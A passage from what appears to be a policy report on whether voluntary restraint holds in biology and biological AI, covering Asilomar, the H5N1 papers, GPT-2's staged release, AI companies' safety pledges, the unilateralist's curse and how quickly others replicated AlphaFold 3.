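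The NIH issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. Every institution that took NIH money had to follow them, and private companies complied voluntarily, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) recall in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Congress considered at least 16 bills on the subject in the late 1970s but passed none. The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated, and 20 years later most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

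In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that the pause was "universally observed". Both had helped to organise Asilomar, and they did not explain how anyone had checked. A scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results, but could have kept the work secret.

A later incident shows that outsiders might not have heard about breaches. In March 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that they had copied a rat gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. This was an accidental breach of the guidelines, not of the pause. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, the head of the laboratory discussed the mistake with a senior official at the NIH, which funded the work, and a researcher destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier.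 When the laboratory's directors announced their success to the press in May, they did not mention the first attempt.

The pause also could not restrain a secret state programme. Three respected Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while hiding their links to their country's biological weapons work, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025).

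By 1995 scientists had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health. The pause is good evidence that competing scientists can stop for seven months, but because the feared hazards never appeared, it provides little evidence about whether stopping reduces risk.

### The journal editors' statement

The next attempt came after the anthrax attacks of 2001, when officials and scientists worried that papers on pathogens might help terrorists. In early 2003, 32 editors, mostly based in the United States, agreed to modify or reject a paper if the potential harm of publishing it outweighed the benefits. The agreement had no end date, and each journal applied it in private.

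Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected figures on what reviewers at journals and funding bodies then found.

| Who reviewed | What they reviewed | What they flagged | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | A sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted after the 2003 statement | 3, or about one in 5,300 | Extra biosecurity review |
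| Nature Publishing Group | 74,000 biology submissions, 2005–2008 | 28, or about one in 2,600 | None rejected for this reason |
| Wellcome Trust, a British research funder | Grant applications, 2009 to early 2014 | 2 | Both turned down on scientific merit |
| NIH | 785 projects using especially dangerous pathogens or toxins, early 2012 | 10, or about one in 80 | Classed as dual-use research of concern |

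Rappert found no case since 2003 in which a formal civilian review had finally concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. Some of the editors did set up the reviews they had promised, but those reviews hardly ever changed what was published, and many journals never adopted a policy.

### Why did reviewers flag so little?

The figures puzzled Rappert because the US government had spent billions of dollars on biodefence research after 2001, much of it on the kind of work that might raise concern. Perhaps very little of the research was dangerous, or perhaps reviewers did not look hard enough or had no good way to judge what they saw.

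The NIH figures are the best evidence that little of the research was dangerous. NIH staff looked only at projects involving the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, where concern should have been most common, and flagged just over 1 percent. Most biology papers don't involve such pathogens, so a journal should expect a much lower rate.

However, all ten flagged projects were among the 381 that the NIH funded at outside institutions. It flagged none of the 404 in its own laboratories. If projects in the two groups had been equally likely to be flagged, all ten would have fallen in the outside group by chance less than once in a thousand times. The in-house scientists may have done less risky work, or their projects may have been judged more leniently.

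Rappert gives several reasons to think reviewers missed risks. The system relied on scientists to report concerns, but many knew little about misuse. Reviewers considered one paper at a time, and since most papers add only a little to earlier work, authors could nearly always reply that the dangerous part was already known. The 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, for example, completed a long series of funded and published studies that nobody had assessed as a whole.

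Reviewers also had no agreed method for weighing harm against benefit. In practice they assumed that research was beneficial and expected anyone worried to prove the risk, which nobody could do because there had been so few biological attacks to learn from.

A 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science suggests that formal reviews missed many changes scientists made to their work. Nearly one in six respondents had changed something about their research because of worries about bioterrorism, such as whether to do it, whom to work with or how to communicate it. Only 16 percent of those contacted completed the survey, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply. But even if none of the nonrespondents had changed anything, about 2.5 percent of the scientists contacted had, a far higher rate than the journals'.

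The survey counted scientists and the journals counted papers, which makes the comparison less striking. Suppose each scientist had written 50 papers and the 2.5 percent who made a change had altered only one each. Then one paper in 2,000 would have been altered, close to the rate at Nature Publishing Group. Scientists who drop an experiment or leave out a detail also give reviewers less to find, so the journals' low numbers could partly reflect earlier restraint by scientists.

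An audit could settle much of this. Independent experts would read a random sample of papers that reviewers had passed, without knowing what the reviewers had decided. If they read 3,000 and found none that deserved a flag, the rate of missed papers would very probably be below one in 1,000. They would need clear criteria, because the experts who assessed the iGEM projects described earlier disagreed widely.

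Without an audit, the most plausible explanation is that few papers were flagged mainly because few came near a dangerous subject, and that the flags had so little effect because nobody had decided beforehand what would be too dangerous to publish. Reviewers of biological AI models should also expect to flag very few, so they will need another way to show that they are reviewing carefully, such as testing themselves on models already known to be worrying.

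### The H5N1 papers

The main exception to this pattern came in late 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on how H5N1 bird flu might come to spread through the air between mammals. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed both papers and advised the journals to publish them without certain details.

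That advice lasted a few months. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full once their authors and health officials had worked out how to explain them to the public. In March the board met again and voted in favour of publishing revised versions of both, by 12 to 6 in one case. It cited new information that made the work look less immediately useful for causing harm and more useful for public health. One member complained in a leaked letter that the board had sought a way out of a difficult situation instead of doing a proper analysis. Both papers appeared that year.

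Redaction would have required the authors, two journals and several governments to agree. It would also have required a system for getting the missing details to the health officials and scientists who needed them, and none existed. Microsoft's later arrangement with IBBIS shows that such a system can be built, but the company's researchers planned it before their paper came out rather than improvising during an international dispute.

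Meanwhile, about 40 influenza researchers had agreed to pause this kind of H5N1 experiment for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to about a year while governments decided on rules. No breach is publicly known. The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, and early in 2013 the health department set special conditions for funding these experiments. As in 1974, scientists paused their work for a limited time and a funder then set rules.

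In the same controversy, researchers kept to the pause, but redaction failed. They could carry out the pause themselves, and because the leading groups all stopped, none lost ground to the others. Redaction put the burden on two teams that had already finished their results.

A smaller case shows that withholding details can work when few people have to agree. In 2013 researchers reported a new form of botulinum toxin that had no effective treatment. After consulting US agencies, and with the journal's agreement, they published the paper without the toxin's genetic sequence, which they intended to withhold until an antitoxin was available. Rappert found it notable that the researchers had proposed the restriction themselves.

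### GPT-2

The earliest AI case is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI declined to publish the full weights because people might use the model to produce misleading or abusive text. It released a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement. OpenAI used the time to work with outside researchers on misuse and on detecting machine-written text, and reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

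This plan needed only OpenAI's agreement, and OpenAI kept to it. But other groups could build the same kind of model, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced plans to release a replication in the summer, then decided against it after discussions with OpenAI and others. On 22 August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size. They estimated that training it had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

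OpenAI's restraint therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months, not nine. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, so the delay may not have prevented much harm. The case is closer to biological AI than either of the biologists' pauses because it involved weights that a small team could reproduce. Leahy's decision suggests that a norm can persuade people outside the company that started it, but the Brown release shows that this helps little when even one group disagrees.

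In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and offered it through a hosted service instead of repeating the experiment. This also let the company sell access.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, adopted a less demanding measure in 2020, requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Unlike OpenAI, the conference could refuse papers, and that year it rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

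Most papers included a statement, which readers could easily check, but their quality varied. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and found large differences in how fully authors engaged with the task and how willing they were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. NeurIPS had already replaced the separate statement in 2021 with a checklist on which authors reported, among many other things, whether they had discussed potential negative impacts.

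So many authors complied partly because writing a paragraph takes almost no effort. Their compliance is little evidence of restraint, since nobody had to delay a paper or test a model. A journal that asked developers of biological AI for a short biosecurity statement could expect much the same result unless it also asked for evidence, such as a dated evaluation report.

### AI companies' pledges

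The companies that build general-purpose models have made larger promises. In July 2023 seven of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to test their models for biological and other serious risks. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that, by the end of 2024, each company had done what it promised.

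Companies scored 53 percent on average, ranging from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple. The average falls to about 47 percent without the questions on labelling AI-made images and sound, on which companies scored 92 percent, in many cases because they did not make any. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for every type of risk named in the pledge.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, which matters to any developer who plans to withhold a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, so the average could not exceed 21 percent. Wang and colleagues report the average as both 17 and 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits those scores.

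A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because companies had promised to report publicly on only some of these matters, and some have good reasons to keep security measures secret. The early signatories may already have been more careful, so a high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. The White House set up no system for checking, so outsiders had to rely on what companies chose to publish.

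At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises. Each would publish a framework defining the risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The details were due before the next summit, in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. Four more companies signed later. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows that 12 of the 20 published a framework and six published nothing. Of the other two, IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

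Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. These industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that much of the shortfall was avoidable. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, which makes it hard to say what would count as a breach.

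Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to 48 percent. In one revision, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text mentioned a doubling of the rate of progress, while the new text referred only to substantial acceleration.

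Readers would often have missed such changes. Companies published some explanation for eight of the revisions, but those explanations did not fully identify 64 percent of the changes and did not identify 30 percent at all. Weakened commitments were more likely to go unexplained than strengthened ones. Language models did much of the coding for this study, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu's checks suggest that the general pattern is sound, though the exact percentages might shift by a few points.

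Anthropic made the clearest retreat openly, when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic 2026). The company had previously promised to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the new version dropped this promise, partly because executives saw little sense in binding themselves while competitors raced ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

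The policy led Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, but the company could still release that model. A pause would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage to rivals, and the company abandoned its promise to pause before it ever had to keep it.

Competition could weaken other companies' promises in the same way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several systems of AI governance, argues that when one laboratory lowers its standards, others have a commercial reason to follow. Laws in the European Union and California now back parts of the Seoul pledge, but they are aimed at large general-purpose models.

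### What the restraints that held had in common

| Restraint | Who had to agree | Who could see a breach | What would end it | Did it hold? | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Laboratories using a new technique | Colleagues, if the work was published | Better evidence or containment, after a planned meeting | Apparently | NIH guidelines |
| Editors' statement, 2003 | 32 editors | Each journal, in private | Nothing | In form, with little effect | US policy on funded research, for some of the same work |
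| H5N1 redaction, 2011–12 | Authors, journals and governments | Anyone who read the papers | Not settled | No | Publication of revised papers |
| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | About 40 researchers | Colleagues and funders | New rules from governments | Apparently | Special conditions for US funding |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI, then anyone able to copy it | Anyone | OpenAI's judgement at each stage | At OpenAI, but not elsewhere | Hosted access to GPT-3 |
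| NeurIPS statements, 2020 | Authors who wanted to present a paper | Anyone | Nothing | In form, with uneven quality | A checklist |
| AI companies' pledges, from 2023 | 16 companies, then 20 | Outsiders, in part | A company's decision to revise its policy | Partly | Revised frameworks and some legal duties |

The two pauses on experiments held best. In both, the scientists who could do the work formed a fairly small community, and they agreed to stop at the same time. They could easily tell which experiments the pause covered, and they expected it to end. A funder was also ready to turn the temporary promise into lasting rules.

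Being able to see a breach mattered less for compliance than one might expect. NeurIPS statements were public, but that did not make authors write good ones. Visibility was still necessary for judging whether a restraint had held. Secret recombinant DNA work might have gone unnoticed, so the evidence that the 1974 pause held rests heavily on its organisers' word.

These conditions come from only two successful pauses, and both met nearly all of them, so the cases don't show which condition was essential. The best clue is the H5N1 case, in which the same scientists accepted a shared pause on future work while the plan to censor two finished papers collapsed. This suggests that sharing the burden matters a great deal, although redaction was also harder to carry out.

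Biological AI meets few of the conditions at present. It has many developers in many countries, and they don't stop together, so a group that waits for an evaluation does so while its rivals remain free to publish. No funder is clearly ready to take over, since the US policy of July 2026 doesn't restrict most purely computational work. Developers are being asked to hold back finished papers and model weights, which resembles the H5N1 redaction more than the pause.

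The field does better on defining what the restraint covers. Pannu and colleagues list the capabilities that make a model worrying, much as Berg and colleagues' letter listed the experiments to defer, though nobody has agreed on the thresholds. A wait for test results could also have a clear end and be much shorter than seven months. Breaches would be easier to spot than in 1974 if developers published dated records of their evaluations.

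A narrower agreement would meet more of the conditions. For example, far fewer groups build models to predict how viruses evade immunity than build biological AI as a whole. These groups could agree to put every new model through the same short test before releasing it. Unlike the virologists of 2012, however, they could not count on being the only people able to do the work, because a newcomer outside the agreement might build a similar model cheaply.

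## Does one developer's restraint help if others release?

Suppose a group trains a model that predicts how viruses evade immunity, finds it works worryingly well and withholds it. Three months later, a start-up publishes the weights of an equivalent model. The start-up gets the credit, and anyone who wants to misuse such a model can download it. The first group seems to have given up a discovery without making anybody safer.

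Some people already think this way about hacking. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries that nobody can now keep AI's offensive abilities out of the wrong hands, because freely available models have caught up with restricted ones. The same could happen in biology. But this argument assumes that a freely available equivalent will appear, and leaves out what people can do before then.

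### What a delay can buy

The replication lag is the time between a developer withholding a model and someone else openly releasing an equivalent. During the lag, people who would misuse the model but can't build their own don't have access to it. Suppose, for illustration, that there were a 1 percent chance each year of somebody using the model to cause serious harm. A three-month lag would then avoid about a quarter of a percentage point of risk. A short delay therefore achieves little unless someone uses the time to reduce the risk.

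In three months, a group with an evaluator ready could test its model at the pace of SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, repeat any doubtful result and still have weeks left. Improving DNA screening can take much longer. Microsoft's researchers began their screening project in 2023 and published it in October 2025. A developer who discovers that a model could help someone evade screening should therefore tell DNA suppliers privately at once. The same problem exists in cybersecurity, where the UK AI Security Institute has warned that a shorter gap between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

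Defenders can also use the withheld model. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes giving trusted researchers the company's latest AI systems to help them design vaccines and other countermeasures, but doesn't report how much time this has saved. A three-month head start would not be enough to finish a vaccine, though it might be enough to choose which candidates to test.

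Finally, restraint can set an example, as OpenAI's did for the student who shelved a replication of GPT-2, even if it doesn't persuade everyone.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous model can be released even if every group able to release it means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each group estimates whether releasing the model would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. If release would do more harm than good, most groups may judge this correctly, but a single overly optimistic group can still release the model. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake.

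One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one group releases it is:

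P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten groups each independently have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to release a model, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Halving each group's chance of error to 5 percent would lower this to about 40 percent, though no study has shown that a training course can do that. If all ten groups accepted one shared evaluation with a 10 percent chance of error, the chance of release would be 10 percent, because there would be only one judgement to get wrong.

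By the same formula, if one of the ten groups decided never to release such a model, the chance of a release would fall only from 65 to 61 percent. If five groups did so, it would fall to 41 percent. One developer's restraint lowers the chance more when more of the others also hold back. If only two potential releasers remained, one of them dropping out would cut the chance from 19 to 10 percent.

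All these figures, except the one for a shared evaluation, depend on the groups making their mistakes independently. But real developers read the same papers and often use the same tests. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of release would be 10 percent however many groups there were, and one group's restraint would make no difference unless all the others held back too. Real developers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a flaw in a common test misleads all ten groups, and each group makes enough mistakes of its own to bring its total error rate to 10 percent. The chance of release is then about 45 percent.

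Sharing a decision also has a drawback, since a shared evaluation that wrongly flags a harmless and useful model would stop every group from releasing it. When groups decide separately, such a model will almost certainly become available, because only one group needs to release it. The table compares several ways of deciding, assuming that errors are independent and that each judge is as likely to misjudge a harmless model as a dangerous one.

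| How the ten groups decide | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a harmless model stays unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone, with a 10% error | 65% | Almost zero |
| Each alone, with a 5% error | 40% | Almost zero |
| Each needs its own outside reviewer to agree | 10% | Almost zero |
| All accept one shared evaluation | 10% | 10% |
| All accept a majority vote of the ten | 0.01% | 0.2% |

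A separate outside reviewer for each group would do as much to stop a dangerous model as a shared evaluation, without the risk that one mistake blocks a harmless model everywhere. It would also be easier to arrange, since the groups would not have to agree on a single evaluator. A majority vote looks best, but it depends most on the voters making their errors independently. If a flawed test had a 5 percent chance of misleading everyone, the vote would go wrong at least 5 percent of the time.

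Groups that can't coordinate could each demand stronger evidence of safety. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that a group should act only if its estimate is favourable by at least 0.54 standard deviations when there are two groups, or one standard deviation when there are four. In practice, a developer who thinks a model is safe to publish should ask why nobody else has released one like it. Other groups may have held back for commercial reasons or never got round to it, but one may have seen a worrying test result.

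Bostrom and colleagues accepted that people who defied their peers have often done good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They suggested that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to them, argues that acting without general consent usually turns out well. That could easily be true of most biological AI models, since most have no plausible capability of concern. The argument is weaker for publishing the weights of the few that do, because nobody can undo the release if the developer misjudged the risk.

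### How quickly did others rebuild AlphaFold 3?

The calculation covers whether anyone releases a model but leaves out how soon. The best-documented case in biological AI of how long others take to replicate a model is AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules, including some drugs.

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, a drug developer, described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). They had published the code for AlphaFold 2, but this time they provided only pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a computer can't run. Scientists could use the model through a free server, but only for non-commercial work and at first only ten times a day. They also couldn't submit new molecules of their own, such as potential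 drugs.

Structural biologists began drafting a protest letter to *Nature* almost immediately. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues' *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* complained that the restrictions prevented others from checking the paper's claims, and that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. After more than 500 people had signed, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

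Other groups did not wait. By early June several teams were trying to build fully accessible versions, as Callaway (2024) reported in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*

| Date | What became available | Months after the paper |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | HelixFold3, from the Chinese company Baidu, for non-commercial use | 3 |
| October 2024 | Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery, for any use but without the training code | 5 |
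| 11 November 2024 | AlphaFold 3's own code, with weights for approved academics | 6 |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1, from MIT, with code and weights for any use | 6 |
| October 2025 | OpenFold3, from an open-source consortium | 17 |
| By March 2026 | Protenix-v1, from ByteDance, for any use | 22 |

Google DeepMind kept its promise but limited access to AlphaFold 3. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could request the weights, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. In *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, Goddard (2024) told users of a molecular-graphics program that applicants filled in a form and waited two or three days for approval.

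The lag depends on what counts as an equivalent. Academics had a usable rival to AlphaFold 3 after three months, and companies had one after about five, but these early versions did not necessarily match it at everything. Intelligibberish's *ByteDance's Protenix-v1 Beats AlphaFold3* (2026) describes Protenix-v1 as the first open-source model to outperform AlphaFold 3, though only on several benchmarks. For a hazardous ability, the relevant date would be when an open model became good enough to help someone cause harm, which could be well before it matched the original.

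AlphaFold 3 was probably easier to replace than many models would be. Its developers published a detailed account of the method, most of the training data were public, and drug companies badly wanted something they could use. The restrictions also encouraged competition. According to Ouyang, writing for MIT's Jameel Clinic, the Boltz-1 team set out to build an equivalent because AlphaFold 3 was available only for academic research. When a developer withholds a commercially valuable model, others are likely to try to build their own.

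### Commerce or biosecurity?

Google DeepMind gave a commercial reason for the restrictions. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (The Decoder, 2024).

Biosecurity came into the dispute mainly through the journal. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended publication without code by saying that the journal considers many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). But the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* pointed out that Google DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason for withholding the code.

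Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) published the company's own assessment, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, on the same day as the paper. They reported consulting more than 50 experts and concluded that the company could release AlphaFold 3 safely because it did not materially increase risk compared with other readily available structure-prediction tools. They were assessing release through a server, which is easier to control than a download, but their comparison with existing tools would also have been a reason to publish the weights.

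Google DeepMind blocked a few viral protein sequences on the AlphaFold 3 server as a trial of biosecurity screening that riskier models might need later. Almost all the other restrictions were commercial. The developers did not think the model was dangerous, so nobody prepared defences against it while it was withheld. AlphaFold 3 is therefore useful evidence about how long a withheld model stays unique, but not about whether withholding a model improves security.

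### Would other models have the same lag?

More recent estimates are available for general-purpose models. Epoch AI found that, from January 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined index of capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap may be similar in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found one leading Chinese open-weight model only a few months behind its closed rivals on both cyber and biological tasks.

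These gaps are close to the three to six months for AlphaFold 3, but that may be a coincidence. Large companies compete to improve general-purpose models, so someone is always trying to catch up. A model that predicts one property of one family of viruses might have no competitors. If its developers had collected their own laboratory data, a rival would have to repeat the experiments, which could take years. But a competent group might need only weeks to rebuild a small model trained on public data, or could ask a coding agent to do it in an afternoon. Also, most leading biological models are open-weight, so there is often no closed leader to catch up with.

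The lag before others can match a restricted tool may also shrink. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum warned that general-purpose agents may increasingly be able to use published papers and open-source software to approximate restricted biological tools.

A developer can better estimate how long its restraint would delay others by looking at its own model than by using an industry average. It should consider whether another group could get the data, whether it has already described the method, whether anyone else is working on the same problem, and whether a company would pay for the result. A group with unique data and no close rivals might delay an equivalent model by years. A group that is one of six training similar models on a public database should expect a delay of months at most, and would do better to persuade the other five to wait as well.

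### What openness would have provided

A delay also postpones the benefits of release, and open models provide some that a hosted service can't, such as scrutiny. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University told GEN that after AlphaFold 2 came out, many researchers studied when it succeeded and why it failed. He and his colleagues built OpenFold, a version they could retrain, and found that it could predict the rough shape of one common protein structure after training only on another. They could not have done that experiment through a server. The finding also matters for safety, because a model that can generalise in this way might recover abilities that its developers had tried to remove by excluding data.

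Defenders also use open models. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency supported Boltz-1 through a programme to find medical countermeasures against new threats, according to MIT News. Curtis and colleagues pointed to a COVID-19 vaccine made with computationally designed proteins, which South Korea and the United Kingdom approved. Giving trusted partners access helps defenders a company already knows, but it may miss a small laboratory with a good idea in a country where the company has no contacts.

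Delays could also hold up treatments. Griffin and colleagues describe how Matthew Higgins's team at the University of Oxford used AlphaFold to help determine the full structure of a malaria protein that is a promising vaccine target. Malaria kills about 610,000 people a year, so even a short delay to an effective vaccine would be serious. In Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery but only if we can trust it*, researchers estimate that AlphaFold's predicted structures could significantly speed up about a third of drug-discovery projects, in some cases by up to a few years.

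Withholding a tool for three months doesn't usually delay a medicine by three months, because most of the work on a medicine comes later. When AlphaFold 3 appeared, the chemist Derek Lowe noted that researchers cannot tell from a better structure whether a drug will pass toxicity tests. Some projects can also use a hosted version while they wait. AlphaFold 3's server helped little because its ban on new molecules ruled out the work that many drug researchers most wanted to do. A developer who restricts a model for security could avoid this problem by blocking only the worrying uses and letting drug researchers submit their own molecules.

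For most biological models, the open-science side has the better argument, because withholding a harmless model delays useful work and protects nobody. The case for delaying release is strongest when a model has a capability of concern that others can't easily reproduce. Even then, the developer should decide in advance what would end the restriction. Once someone else openly releases a model that is equally capable at the task of concern, keeping the first one private adds very little protection, and scientists still go without it. The models must be compared on that task, because an open rival with better overall scores could still be much worse at predicting how a virus evades immunity.

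## What could make the norms hold?

A developer who waits for an evaluation gains little if rivals publish anyway, and goodwill alone is unlikely to make hundreds of groups keep the same promise. But those groups need money, somewhere to publish and data to train on. Funders, journals and data holders could each require an evaluation before providing these, and governments could require one by law.

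### Funders

A funder usually sees a project before training starts, when the developer can still easily change the data or the release plan. The funder can refuse the grant, attach conditions or stop payments. In both of the research pauses that held, a funder later turned the temporary promise into lasting rules.

NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* is a voluntary pledge for funders of life-science research. Signatories promise to review the biosafety and biosecurity of proposals before funding them, and to check afterwards that researchers follow good practice. They also agree to write a plan for doing this, put a person or team in charge and share what they learn with other funders.

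The compact gives examples of how to keep these promises, and several would suit model developers. A grant agreement could require researchers to report changes that create new risks, provide for review of their publications and data, and let the funder suspend payments after a major violation. A funder could also set aside part of each grant for safety work, and that money might pay for an evaluation.

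However, the compact's suggested review before funding applies to projects that involve highly transmissible and virulent agents or could generate them. It covers computational research with harmful applications "when transitioning from digital designs to physical biological systems and materials". A group that trained a model and published the weights without making any biological material might never reach that point. The compact therefore covers biological AI models only if a funder chooses to apply it more broadly. NTI allows for revisions in consultation with signatories, and adding one sentence about releasing models would bring them within the compact's scope.

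The compact's signatories share their experience with each other but do not have to publish it, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a funder has ever refused a grant or changed a project because of the compact. The compact also has no power over a company that funds its own research.

### Journals and preprint servers

A journal can refuse a manuscript or ask for an evaluation report first, but by then the preprint is often public. A preprint server receives the paper earlier and can decline to post it. But developers usually post the model weights elsewhere, and a rejected author can post the same paper on another site.

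Current checks are limited. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting framework that journals piloted from 2017 to 2019. The framework gave authors a box to disclose any dual-use oversight, but no structure for explaining how they had assessed the risk. The paper calls existing measures for preprints weak and largely ineffective. The July 2026 US policy on high-risk research adds little pressure, since the government only suggests that journals "consider" special review procedures.

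Sharma and colleagues collected 52,713 English-language preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025 to find out how much potentially sensitive material a preprint server carries. They searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents, technical terms and policy terms, which left 2,361 papers. They then had GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, score the 1,000 newest from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, based on their titles and abstracts. It scored each paper three times, and 232 papers averaged at least 3 on one or more criteria.

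If the newest 1,000 were typical of the 2,361, about 550 of the original preprints, or roughly 1 percent, would be flagged. That is more than 25 times the rate at which Nature Publishing Group flagged biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, but the two rates measure different things. Only 114 of the 232 papers reached the threshold on a criterion for dual-use research of concern. The rest qualified on criteria about pandemic pathogens or criteria the researchers devised themselves.

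The scores were also only modestly reliable. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under the 0.80 recommended for firm conclusions, depending on the criterion. About half the criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative findings. A second model, gpt-oss, gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. The share of papers flagged could therefore depend heavily on which model scores them, and no large group of human experts has checked which model is more accurate.

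Reading only titles and abstracts could make the estimate too high or too low, because an alarming abstract may describe a harmless experiment and a hazardous method may appear only in the full text.

For biological AI, the larger weakness is the keyword filter. A preprint about a general protein model might not name a dangerous agent, so the filter would discard it before it reached the language model. To address this, a preprint server could ask authors whether their paper accompanies a model, which capabilities of concern they considered and when they finished any evaluation. Sharma and colleagues propose a similar self-declaration for dual-use content. Authors could still lie, but they couldn't overlook the question.

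The workload looks manageable. Five hundred and fifty papers over two years is about five a week, which a few specialists could read. If they posted the harmless ones within a day or two, the check would barely delay most authors.

### Data holders

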